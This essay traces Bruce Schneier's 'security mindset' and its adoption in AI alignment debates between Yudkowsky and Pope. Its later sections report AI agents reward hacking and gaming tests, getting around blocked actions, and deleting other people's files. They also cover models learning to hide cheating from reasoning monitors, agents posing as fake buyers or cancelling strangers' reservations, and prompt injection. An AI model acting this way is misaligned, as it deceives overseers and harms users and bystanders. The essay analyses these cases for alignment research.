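# Bruce Schneier's security mindset and how computer security researchers view AI alignment

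## What Schneier meant by the security mindset

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could misuse a system or make it fail. The phrase became common mostly through Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer. In the 1990s he designed the cipher Blowfish, helped design another, Twofish, wrote the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and started *Crypto-Gram*, a monthly security newsletter. On 20 March 2008 *Wired* published his short essay *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, and five days later he posted the same text on his blog as *The Security Mindset*.

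Schneier's 2008 essay doesn't discuss AI, though he has written about it since. The connection was made later by people who work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), credited the phrase to Schneier in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) and argued that alignment needs the same mindset. People in security work against an adversary, an intelligent party that searches for ways to make a system fail. *AI safety mindset*, an Alignment Forum article that quotes Schneier, raises the concern that an AI smarter than its designers might also find routes they had not foreseen.

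### The essay's examples

Uncle Milton Industries has sold ant farms to children since 1956. Schneier and a friend once opened one and found no ants in the box, only a card where the buyer writes an address so that the company can mail some. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail. Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants "to anyone you tell them to," since he noticed that nobody checks whether the address belongs to the person who filled in the card.

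SmartWater is a liquid with a unique identifier linked to one owner. People paint it on their valuables so that they can later prove ownership. Schneier's idea was to paint his own on someone else's valuables and then call the police. This is worse than the ants example because it abuses a security product. A trace of SmartWater shows only that someone with that bottle once got near the object, and the scheme depends on everyone treating that as proof of ownership.

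Schneier took his longest example from a student's post, *Security Review* (2008), on the UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog. The student had left her purse at home when she went to collect her car from a Toyota service centre in Bellevue, Washington, but she got the car by giving her last name. Her husband had dropped it off and the dealer's database held only his name, so the attendant had some reason to doubt that the car was hers. She then worked out that a thief could get a name by listening at the counter in the morning, guessing a common one, or riding the customer van and striking up a conversation.

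She concluded that the dealership should leave its policy alone, though Schneier does not repeat this. She reasoned that the owner would discover the theft when collecting the car, the police would look out for the plates, the licensing department checks serial numbers, and in some states a first conviction can bring 20 years in prison. Schneier says one can quibble with the analysis, but he counts all that as domain expertise and thinks the important point is that she noticed the gap and questioned it. So the mindset he describes does not require anyone to fix every hole.

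Security professionals may define the mindset more broadly. In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset, and sorted what they described into monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating whether the flaws matter in a larger context. By that definition, the student's decision to leave the policy alone is also part of the mindset. Because the interviewees were describing themselves, the study is better evidence of what they think they do than of whether it makes them good at their jobs.

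### Making things work and making things fail

"Good engineering involves thinking about how things can be made to work," Schneier writes, whereas someone with the security mindset thinks about how to make them fail, as an attacker or a criminal would. He blames the poor security of voting machines, medical devices and internet protocols on designers who are so busy making them work that they never consider how someone might break them.

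He had explained why this matters nearly a decade earlier, in *Why Computers Are Insecure* (1999). Programmers build software by trying it and fixing whatever goes wrong. This works for functions, but a product can do everything its maker wanted and still have a security hole. With an encrypted phone, for example, you can make calls, receive calls, try to eavesdrop and fail, and still have no idea whether the phone is secure. Ordinary use will never reveal such failures, so somebody has to look for them. He thought the only reasonable test was for people to review the product's specification, design, code and operation. Such a review is slow and expensive, and even a clean one doesn't prove the product is secure.

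Schneier doubts that many people think this way naturally. He has wondered how much of the habit is innate, and holds that it is far easier to teach someone cryptography, safecracking or document forgery than to teach this way of looking at the world. That is why he was interested in *CSE 484* (2008), an undergraduate computer security class at the University of Washington. Its instructor, Tadayoshi Kohno, was trying to teach this mindset, and one of his students wrote the dealership post as an assignment.

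Kohno was using the phrase before Schneier's essay appeared. He posted the assignment on the UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog in November 2007, and explained the security mindset in an accompanying post with an imaginary product, the Miracle Foo. One person sees the advertisement and can't wait to use it, while another thinks it's neat and wonders whether somebody could subvert its security or privacy, and how. Students had to contribute something every week. In a security review, they had to name at least two assets worth protecting, two adversaries and two weaknesses, then suggest defences and weigh the risk. Kohno wanted them to learn the habit because it would still be useful in ten years, when some of the technology he taught would be out of date.

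People in other professions soon said that their own training already taught the security mindset. The day after the *Wired* essay, Colin Percival wrote in *Security is Mathematics* (2008) that universities had been training people in it for centuries. He pointed to his second-year analysis course, where a proof that skipped one case was wrong and the average mark on the first midterm was 29%. Most security problems, he argued, come from cases that programmers skip, such as an oversized input, a corrupted file, or a connection that closes at the wrong moment. In *The "Security Mindset" and "Thinking Like a Lawyer"*, a law teacher answered the question of whether anyone can teach the mindset with "Hell, yes: I've been doing it for years." Law students repeatedly study how things went wrong. Pat Cahalan, a commenter on Schneier's blog, only partly accepted Percival's case. He wrote that mathematical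 systems are usually closed and real security systems usually are not, so a mathematician can reason rigorously within a system and still miss an attack that comes from outside it.

By 2012 Schneier had softened his view a little. He still wasn't sure that anyone could teach the mindset, but he was certain that a teacher could encourage it. A few weeks earlier he had passed on a story about two professors who told a cyberwarfare class of 20 to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory, and to cheat. Anyone they caught would fail, but they caught nobody. One student learned ten digits and made up the rest, correctly betting that the instructors were too lazy to check. The exercise shows that students can think like attackers when someone tells them to, but the security professionals Schneier describes "just can't help it" and do so unprompted in shops and polling stations.

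### Harmless failures

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded to the ant farm story the same month in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of CITP, the university's technology policy centre. He granted that nothing terrible follows from misdirected ants, but said that a person with the security mindset finds the possibility irritating, thinks somebody should have dealt with it, and remembers it for later. Felten calls such a case a harmless failure, in which an adversary can cause an anomalous outcome that does no direct damage. He wants to eliminate these failures because a clever adversary can often combine several into something dangerous. One commenter gave the example of a notorious spammer who told reporters that people who didn't want his mail could just delete it. People responded by signing him up for paper catalogues on hundreds of websites.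 One unwanted catalogue would have been harmless, but he was soon overwhelmed by them.

Felten's own example is donotreply.com. Suppose an airline emails a passenger about a delayed flight and doesn't want a reply, so it gives the sender's address as donotreply@donotreply.com, a domain it doesn't own. Anyone can register an unclaimed domain and receive all the mail sent to it. That includes replies from passengers who answer anyway. If the airline has a passenger's address wrong, the mail system also returns the message to its apparent sender, sometimes with a copy of the original inside. In the real case, the domain's owner received bank account statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

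That owner was Chet Faliszek, who had bought the domain for fun in 2000. *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, retold the story from a *Washington Post* report by Brian Krebs. Faliszek was getting mail that customers meant for Capital One and Merrill Lynch, as well as network diagrams and vulnerability data from Yardville National Bank. He posted the best messages on his own blog and took them down for anyone who could prove they had donated to an animal charity. Some senders yelled at him for reading mail they had marked private.

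According to Felten, the companies could have avoided this in two ways. They could have thought carefully about what mail might go to donotreply.com and realised that some of it was dangerous. Or they could have decided to avoid the failure even though it looked harmless. He writes that the first approach protects you if you're clever, while the second "always protects you."

"Always" seems too strong. People can't refuse a harmless failure they haven't noticed, and one of Felten's commenters suspected that the senders never noticed this one, since they told people not to reply and considered the matter closed. Refusing also takes effort, though very little in this case, because a company can put donotreply in front of its own domain name. Asking every customer at a service counter for identification takes more, and the student who got her car back thought it not worth doing. Brad Templeton,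 commenting on Schneier's essay, put the general worry more strongly, writing that a world run by the security mindset is "an armed camp with a moat ..."

### Schneier's rule

Felten ends by warning against relying on your own cleverness, because somebody out there is cleverer and more motivated. Schneier had been telling cipher designers much the same for ten years, starting with "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer", which Schneier (1998) published in *Crypto-Gram* on 15 October. Schneier argues there that anyone, from a complete beginner to a leading expert, can devise a cipher that he can't break himself. It is much harder to create one that nobody else can break after years of trying, and the only way to show that you have done so is to let the best cryptographers spend those years on it.

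Schneier received about two new cipher designs every week, many of them from amateurs. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, he describes a client with no training who insisted on writing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and they broke it again in two. The memo also describes a cryptographer who grew tired of this cycle with another amateur. He laid three envelopes on the table, each containing a different attack on the latest version, and told the man to take one and not to come back until he had found the other two. Nobody heard from the amateur again. Schneier advised beginners to break other people's ciphers first, and he held his own work to a similar standard. His team spent over 1,000 hours attacking their own cipher, Twofish, and weakened versions of it.

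The writer Cory Doctorow named the rule "Schneier's Law" in 2004 and phrased it in terms of security systems in general. In a 2011 blog post, *Schneier's Law*, Schneier pointed out that the idea is much older. Charles Babbage complained in 1864 that everyone who dabbles in deciphering is convinced he can construct a cipher that nobody else can read. Schneier thought his own version made a different point, that people offer their failure to break their own system as proof that it is secure.

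### Don't engineers do this already?

A reader commenting on the blog version of the essay as Fred P disagreed with Schneier, arguing that good engineers have to think about failures, intentional or not, and how to cope with them. Others brought up Henry Petroski's book *To Engineer Is Human*. One of them, YWo, summarised it as saying that engineering is about foreseeing failure, and added that police officers and accountants think this way too and that security people simply enjoy feeling special.

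This is a fair complaint about Schneier's sentence, since an engineer who thought only about how a bridge stays up would be a bad engineer. Cahalan gave the better reply the same day. He said that engineers mostly examine unintelligent failures, such as wind pushing harder than the design allows, a flood softening the soil, or lightning hitting a power line. Security people study "the engineered failure", which an intelligent party causes by gaming the system. A test engineer with 17 years at an electronics plant agreed, describing paranoia about equipment breaking down by itself and users pressing the wrong button, but not about sabotage. Cahalan also conceded that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, so in practice it can be wiser to listen to the engineer.

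Schneier himself had drawn this distinction in 1999. He called safety engineering "programming Murphy's computer" because it guards against random faults, whereas security engineers program "Satan's computer", where an adversary forces faults at the worst time and in the worst way. He credited the Satan phrase to the security researcher Ross Anderson, who coined it in a paper with Roger Needham, according to Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001). A later issue of *Crypto-Gram*, quoted in the blog post *Safety vs Security*, gives an airport example. An X-ray machine can spot a knife that a traveller accidentally left in her bag, but an attacker picks a knife made of a material that hardly shows on X-rays and arranges it carefully in the bag.

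An anonymous comment under Felten's post gives an example of how an attacker changes the odds of a failure. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a long random string, and the program reading the file treats the string's next appearance as the end. The program would go wrong if the same string appeared inside the attachment, but the odds of that happening by chance are about one in 2¹⁹², so a programmer can sensibly ignore them as long as nobody is trying to cause a match. If a program generates the "random" string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, though, someone who knows these can predict the string and plant it in a file. The commenter puts the chance of a match in that case at one in 100 or better.

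Few of the examples in Schneier's 2008 essay have much to do with software. He mentions voting machines and laptops full of unencrypted Social Security numbers, but he dwells on a toy, a marking liquid and a service counter. Each of these assumes someone who might exploit the flaw, whether a prankster, a false claimant or a thief. When a reader asked how alike the security and criminal mindsets are, Schneier replied that the similarities were "pretty deep and essential" and that the difference lay in how you act on it. In the exercises he suggests, readers also have to scheme, by working out how to evade a device or how to keep to the letter of a law while getting around its spirit.

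Richard, a commenter on Felten's post, thought it made little difference whether there was a human adversary. He wrote that over a few billion events, chance produces trickier failures than any human adversary. When he had to guarantee a system's integrity, he modelled its failures as deliberate attacks because he had found no better method, even though he knew no intelligent agent was behind them.

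## How Yudkowsky applied it to AI

Yudkowsky made his case for a security mindset in AI mainly in two pieces. He wrote *AI safety mindset* for Arbital, a reference website of the mid-2010s. In November 2017 MIRI published his dialogue on ordinary paranoia, in which Amber, a philanthropist, questions Coral, a computer security professional. Coral mostly speaks for Yudkowsky, who also interrupts to discuss AI himself.

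Neither piece sets the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A process that selects strongly for some outcome will reach rare states of a system that chance would never reach.
2. An advanced AI selects strongly for whatever its objective favours.
3. Some rare states satisfy that objective better than anything its makers had in mind.
4. So the makers need a design that stays safe even where their own assumptions are wrong.

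Yudkowsky argues at length that strong selection finds rare states, which few people dispute. Most of the disagreement is about whether an AI's objective will favour states its makers would hate.

### One kilobyte of input

In the MIRI dialogue, Amber doubts that security needs its own field, since every programmer already tries to stop computers from doing unwanted things. Coral answers with an imaginary system that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them made the system misbehave, that would be only one input in 10²³⁰⁸.

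If the system received a billion random inputs a second for the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, it would receive some 4 × 10²⁶ inputs. The expected number of failures would be that figure divided by 10²³⁰⁸, or roughly 10⁻²²⁸², so random testing would almost certainly never find one. Someone who understands the system might still find one by choosing inputs deliberately.

Coral doesn't show how such a search could work, but *AI safety mindset* gives a good example. A builder protects a random 20-character password with a fortress, a locked room and a mathematical proof that his program only answers "Yep" or "Nope." If the characters were all lowercase letters, there would be about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords. But the program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly.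 An attacker can time the rejections until she knows the first letter, then move on to the second. She needs at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, though she has to repeat each one many times to average out the noise in the timing. The builder's proof was correct, but it didn't cover how long the program takes to answer.

Amber concludes that security is hard because the opponent may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral calls this "almost-right" and says that the optimization matters more than the adversary. She uses "optimization" to mean "systematic, nonrandom forces strongly selecting for particular outcomes." An attacker is one such force, and a training process could be another. Optimization pressure can expose a system's weak points without anyone intending it to, so it fits neither side of Pat Cahalan's division between unintelligent and engineered failures.

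### The password file

Yudkowsky splits the security mindset into an easier half and a harder half. The easier half is ordinary paranoia, which means imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will read the password file, so he hides it in a special part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it as well. Coral points out that the computer must decrypt the file to check a login, so the key is also somewhere on the machine, where an attacker may steal it.

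Amber could hide the key, encrypt it with a second key, and carry on until there were seven. An attacker with one chance in ten of finding each key would have more than one chance in ten million of finding all seven, because the chances aren't independent. Someone who has read the encrypted file and the first hidden key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can get the other keys the same way. Every hiding place also needs its own code, which may contain a bug that lets an attacker read the disk.

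Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still has no password to type in, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read it. Coral would still protect the file in case the hash turns out to be weak, but she wants one main defence that ought to hold by itself. Some security researchers would not count on any single defence to do that.

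Yudkowsky considers this habit of removing assumptions the harder half of the mindset. Coral suggests practising it by writing down, in purely factual terms, why you believe a system is safe. She replaces "Nobody can guess the password", which only restates the hope, with the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The limit on tries assumes at least one second between attempts, less than a month of trying, and fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. People can check statements like these. Fifty bits means about 10¹⁵ equally likely passwords, so a trillion tries gives the attacker roughly one chance in 1,100 of guessing a particular one, and a bank might decide that this isn't safe enough.

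Yudkowsky admits that the division into two halves is his own. He classes the ants and SmartWater, the best-known examples from Schneier's essay, as ordinary paranoia, along with asking other people to attack your design. He models the harder half on Ed Felten's advice to avoid harmless failures. Amber accuses Coral of stealing Schneier's term and applying it to a new idea. Coral replies that security professionals already refuse to bet on whether somebody will register donotreply.com.

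That is a reasonable defence, but the emphasis has changed. Felten was worried about a clever adversary, whereas Coral would avoid the address even if none existed, because she has no idea where bounced mail goes and doesn't want to find out. She admires the developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, for treating every crash as a critical security hole. A crash proves that they were wrong about how their own code behaves, which she finds alarming in itself.

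### Searches that go wrong without an attacker

In the MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls discussing how to measure an AI's rate of self-improvement, to keep it from doing too much unsupervised thinking if a breakthrough came overnight. The other person thought such fast progress unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. For the same reason, he would let an AI use only methods that an operator has approved, instead of relying on the operator to forbid the bad ones in time.

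His main example of a dangerous objective is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general agent. No computer could run AIXI, but it is exactly defined. It acts to maximize the number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control that channel and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted. Nick Hay, a student of his, pointed out that AIXI would get even more reward by taking the channel away from them. Yudkowsky says in *AI safety mindset* that this would not be a malfunction, because it is what the formula specifies.

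Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who thought that a drive to compress sensory data better would lead an AI to do science and make art. Those activities do help with compression, but an AI could do far better by having something send it an encrypted stream of zeros and then the key. The stream looks random until the key arrives, and then it compresses to almost nothing. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber was reluctant to look for such a solution because he liked science and art.

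These examples involve no attacker, and Yudkowsky accepts that this makes the comparison with security imperfect. If everything goes right, he writes, the AI "should not be an adversary," though he calls that a large "if." He also doubts that people could ever secure a system against a superintelligence, and compares the gap to that between mice and humans. His first line of defence is therefore an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. He proposes checking a design with the Omni Test, which asks whether the AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. He says this part of the mindset has no strong counterpart in computer security. AI developers have at least some say in what their systems pursue, unlike banks, which can't choose what burglars want.

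A critic in the comments on the Arbital page thought Yudkowsky was conflating two worries. One is that developers optimize for something, get it, and regret it, as with AIXI. The other is that they train a system for one thing and get a system that pursues another. The critic was willing to assume that a maximizer might maximize very well, but found it "considerably more speculative" that training anything impressive could produce a malicious superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a system with the wrong goal might deliberately pass for one with the right goal, so developers who fix the differences they know about still can't tell how many are left.

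The same critic also disagreed about what to do first. In the critic's view, many proposals for controlling AI would fail for simpler reasons, such as making the system 100 times as expensive to run. The critic wanted to find approaches that could work at all before hardening them, and guessed that the same order would have been right in the early days of cryptography.

### Pope's objection

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope argued that training an AI to have good values is not like security. Attackers adapt to a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks, so it soon blocks almost none. Pope considered a training method that produces good values 99% of the time close to a full solution, because nothing then tries to defeat it; he wrote in the comments that the laws governing how training works "are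 not 'thinking back.'"

Pope accepted that AI systems have attackers. ChatGPT's users were already writing prompts to get around its rules, though the chatbot itself wasn't trying to break them. He also accepted that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he argued that no such AI is working against researchers while they decide how to train a model. He thought they should avoid creating one, and noted that Yudkowsky has the same goal but expects it to be much harder to achieve.

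He also doubted that training tends to produce anything like AIXI. He thought a network trained on an objective almost never acquires the goal of maximizing it, just as water settles as low as it can but doesn't dig out the lakebed to get lower.

One commenter replied that the threat comes from the AI itself, which is an intelligence. The commenter agreed that training is a neutral search for a program that scores well. But the program it finds may itself be able to think, so whoever chooses the objective and the data needs to ask in advance what they will produce. Pope and the commenter mainly disagreed about how often training produces a misaligned AI. The commenter thought most objectives would produce one, while Pope thought large pretrained models had already made enormous progress at generalizing correctly from limited instructions.

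Pope's objection is stronger against Schneier's attacker than against optimization pressure. Coral's argument requires that training select strongly for high scores, which it does, and that a system be able to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. It doesn't require training to reason about the designers' defenses as an attacker would.

People also disagreed about what the term meant. Pope took the security mindset to be the claim that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment research will be difficult or valuable. He then listed ways machine learning differs from computer security. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance, and a model usually still works when they double its size, whereas swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol tends to produce nonsense. In a later exchange, another reader objected that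 Pope's account sounded more like good programming practice than like Schneier's essay, which opens with an ant farm.

The reader seems right about the term. Schneier was describing a habit of asking how things fail. A network that survives careless changes may still fail badly on inputs that someone has searched for, just as Coral's system would pass every random test. But Pope's 99% argument doesn't depend on his definition of the term.

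### Reward hacking in 2026

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend, so it is a direct test of whether a system can score highly without behaving well. In September, Yudkowsky's institute published Joseph Rogero's (2026) survey of recent cases, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The institute has an interest in the answer, but most of the survey's evidence comes from other organisations.

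Early systems found exploits more or less by accident, like the simulated boat that circled collecting powerups instead of finishing its race. Recent models often reason openly about how to game their tests. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

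Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 experiment that Rogero reproduces, METR saw reward hacking in 80% of runs, both with the original instructions and when it added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) didn't prompt any model to cheat in its cybersecurity tests either, but all five models tried to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

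This gives Yudkowsky's argument considerable support. Without an outside attacker directing them, the agents found routes that the test designers had not closed, and they often looked for another when developers closed one. Coral expects seven hidden keys to fail in the same way.

It is less clear that the problem grows with capability. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor found more cheating among more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except for Claude, while SpecBench found less reward hacking from more capable models. These results would agree better if stronger optimization reliably meant more cheating. Models that behave well on standard tasks may also start cheating on harder versions, so the rate of cheating depends partly on how hard the test is for the model.

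Pope's side can cite Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December. It measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

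The estimates are too rough for small differences between models to mean much. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise. Google's newer Gemini 4 models also did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, scoring between 8.0% and 19.5%. Evidently, not every advanced model has to cheat frequently, which is what Pope would expect if better training can fix the problem.

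Coral would be less reassured, because even at 0.8% an agent would cheat about eight times in a thousand such tasks. The 25 fixed scenarios are also a small sample of the situations an agent might meet, so a low average is weak evidence about rare failures that something selects for.

Whether an AI agent cheats can depend heavily on its setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate among agents working alone may therefore not hold once they work in teams.

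Pope's 99% argument also assumes that nothing adapts to a safety method, and Rogero describes a counterexample. Developers can have a second AI read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of cheating. If they then use those flags in training, the model may learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating. This requires no intent to deceive, because training rewards undetected cheating more than detected cheating.

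Developers can avoid this by keeping the monitor out of training, and Pope could also point to remedies that work during training. Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. It reduced the problem by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The technique's developers recommend it only alongside other defences, and nobody understands very well why it works.

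## Schneier's own view of AI and alignment

Schneier came to a worry much like Yudkowsky's by thinking about loopholes. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. By that definition, people can hack a tax code or a sport as well as a computer. A typo in a 2017 US tax law left some bereaved military families owing $10,000 or more. Schneier calls the typo a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less tax. But technology companies could use mismatches between Irish, Dutch and American law to move profits abroad, which he counts as a hack.

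An AI might exploit a loophole because someone told it to look for one, or it might do so inadvertently while pursuing an ordinary goal. Schneier worries more about the second case, because nobody may ever notice. In one soccer simulation, an AI player learned to kick the ball out of bounds so that the goalkeeper had to throw it back in, leaving the goal empty. In another case, a programmer wanted his robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture, so he rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back.

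He also discusses Volkswagen, whose engineers knowingly cheated on emissions tests by writing software that detected a test and cleaned up the exhaust only while it lasted. Schneier writes in *When AIs Start Hacking*, a shorter version of the argument, that an AI asked to maximize performance and pass the test might find the same trick without understanding that it was cheating. Programmers can forbid this trick now that it is known, but Schneier expects there will always be others. He writes that however you word a wish, "there is no way to outsmart the genie," because people never state all the exceptions they have in mind. For example, if you ask a friend for coffee, you don't have to add that you don't want a plantation, or a cup snatched from a stranger.

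The coffee example also shows the limits of the argument. Your friend understands an incomplete request because she shares your background knowledge. Incomplete wording is therefore dangerous only if an AI lacks that knowledge or doesn't act on it, and Schneier assumed in 2021 that AIs would never completely understand context. He also expected AI to find hacks first in fields like tax and finance, where a computer can process the rules, the goal and the feedback, and he expected ambiguity to protect most other systems for a while. That protection is much weaker now that agents act on loosely worded requests.

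### Extinction

At the end of May 2023, Schneier signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Within days, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he thought were worth taking seriously but not panicking over. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

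One of his reasons was timing. He agreed with three other writers that runaway AI would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, and that more urgent harms, such as greater inequality and abuse by governments and corporations, deserved more weight. He also quoted his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, in which he regarded fear of AI "more as a mirror of our own society" than as a sign of what was coming. He wrote there that most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with drivers. He repeated the roboticist Rodney Brooks's joke that merely annoying machines will arrive long before belligerent ones, and concluded that people would see new security risks coming well in advance.

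He did worry about catastrophes short of extinction. AI and robots can act on the physical world directly, and they are vulnerable to class breaks, in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind.

Schneier expects early warning, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's wish for designs that stay safe even if a breakthrough comes overnight. Yet in 2025 Schneier endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares of MIRI. In his endorsement, printed in MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he calls the book "sober but highly readable" and the risks of AI "very real". He says that sceptics and believers both need to understand the book's arguments, and should work to make AI more beneficial than harmful.

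Schneier's endorsement commits him to very little, because he doesn't say that the arguments are right, that extinction is likely or that anyone should stop building AI. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, went much further on the same page and called the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. One of the book's praise pages quotes only Schneier's first sentence, which makes him sound more convinced than his full endorsement does.

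Schneier seems more worried about who controls AI. When Bouček asked him in *Bruce Schneier* (2026) which single AI governance measure he would introduce worldwide, he answered, "Break up the tech monopolies." But in the same interview he also named a newer danger, agents so good at doing what you want that they do it in ways you never intended.

### The Genie coefficient

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (July 2026), Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a way to measure that danger. They adapted the name from the Gini coefficient, which measures how far a distribution of income is from perfect equality. Their coefficient would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did.

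They describe two kinds of genie. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, takes a request literally and returns something the user never meant. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change your phone number. A golem genie does what the user meant but causes harm along the way, for instance by hacking an airline to book your flight. An agent can do both in one task. An agent that simply makes a mistake, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, is neither kind of genie.

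Schneier and Raghavan suggest that users should answer for the plain intent of their requests, and that anything contrary to a request's reasonable meaning should count as the AI's misbehaviour. People have to judge what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, as they do in court. One reader, Chris Heinz, objected that a builder who uses steel with a known collapse rate can't defend himself by saying he never intended the bridge to fall. Heinz has a point, because the standard can show that a user didn't ask for the harm, but not whether he was careless to hand over the task or whether the developer should be liable.

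In one of their examples, someone asks an agent to buy one concert ticket from a site that keeps buyers in a virtual waiting room and admits a few at a time. If 50,000 people are waiting and the site picks 10,000 at random, an honest agent has a 20% chance of getting in. If the agent rents cloud servers and poses as another 950,000 buyers, its user is almost certain to get in, while everybody else's chance drops to 1%. The user gets the right ticket, so a benchmark that only checks for a ticket would give the agent full marks. But a reasonable person would have joined the queue, so this is a serious golem failure.

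In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) mention a real case in which an agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

To test for the ticket failure, developers could build an isolated copy of the site and give the agent real tools, including a way to rent servers. In some runs, the agent would have no honest way to get a ticket and should report that. Schneier and Raghavan would score an agent on its worst behaviour, so 99 honest runs wouldn't make up for one with fake buyers. They would also weight each failure by the harm it would cause. To prevent an agent from getting a perfect score by refusing everything, they would check that it completes tasks when it honestly can.

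They would then repeat the test with different harnesses. A harness is the ordinary code around a model that controls when the model is used and which tools it can reach, such as a browser or a bank account. The same model may wait in the queue in one harness and flood the site with requests in another, so they want to score each combination of model and harness. If an agent behaves well only when it needs approval to spend money, a policy could require that approval.

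A drawback of scoring an agent by its worst run is that the result depends on the number of runs. An agent that cheats 1% of the time has about a 78% chance of a clean record over 25 runs, and almost no chance over 1,000. Schneier's own Volkswagen example also suggests that an agent may behave well only when it can tell it is being tested.

### Nobody to filter out

In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan leave prompt injection out of their measure. Prompt injection is when an outsider plants text that tricks an AI into acting against its user, such as a hidden instruction in an email. Developers can look for such text, or limit what an agent will do on a stranger's instructions. But when an agent floods a waiting room to please its user, there is no planted text to find, and Schneier and Raghavan write that "you can't filter for bad instructions because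 the instructions were fine."

Their benchmark still works much like a security test. It sets traps, makes the shortcuts tempting and counts the worst result. Whoever writes the tasks has to think like an attacker, even though the user and the AI are on the same side. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about optimization pressure. But none of the four essays on AI genies that Schneier published between July and September 2026 uses the phrase "security mindset", and he doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Yudkowsky's use of it.

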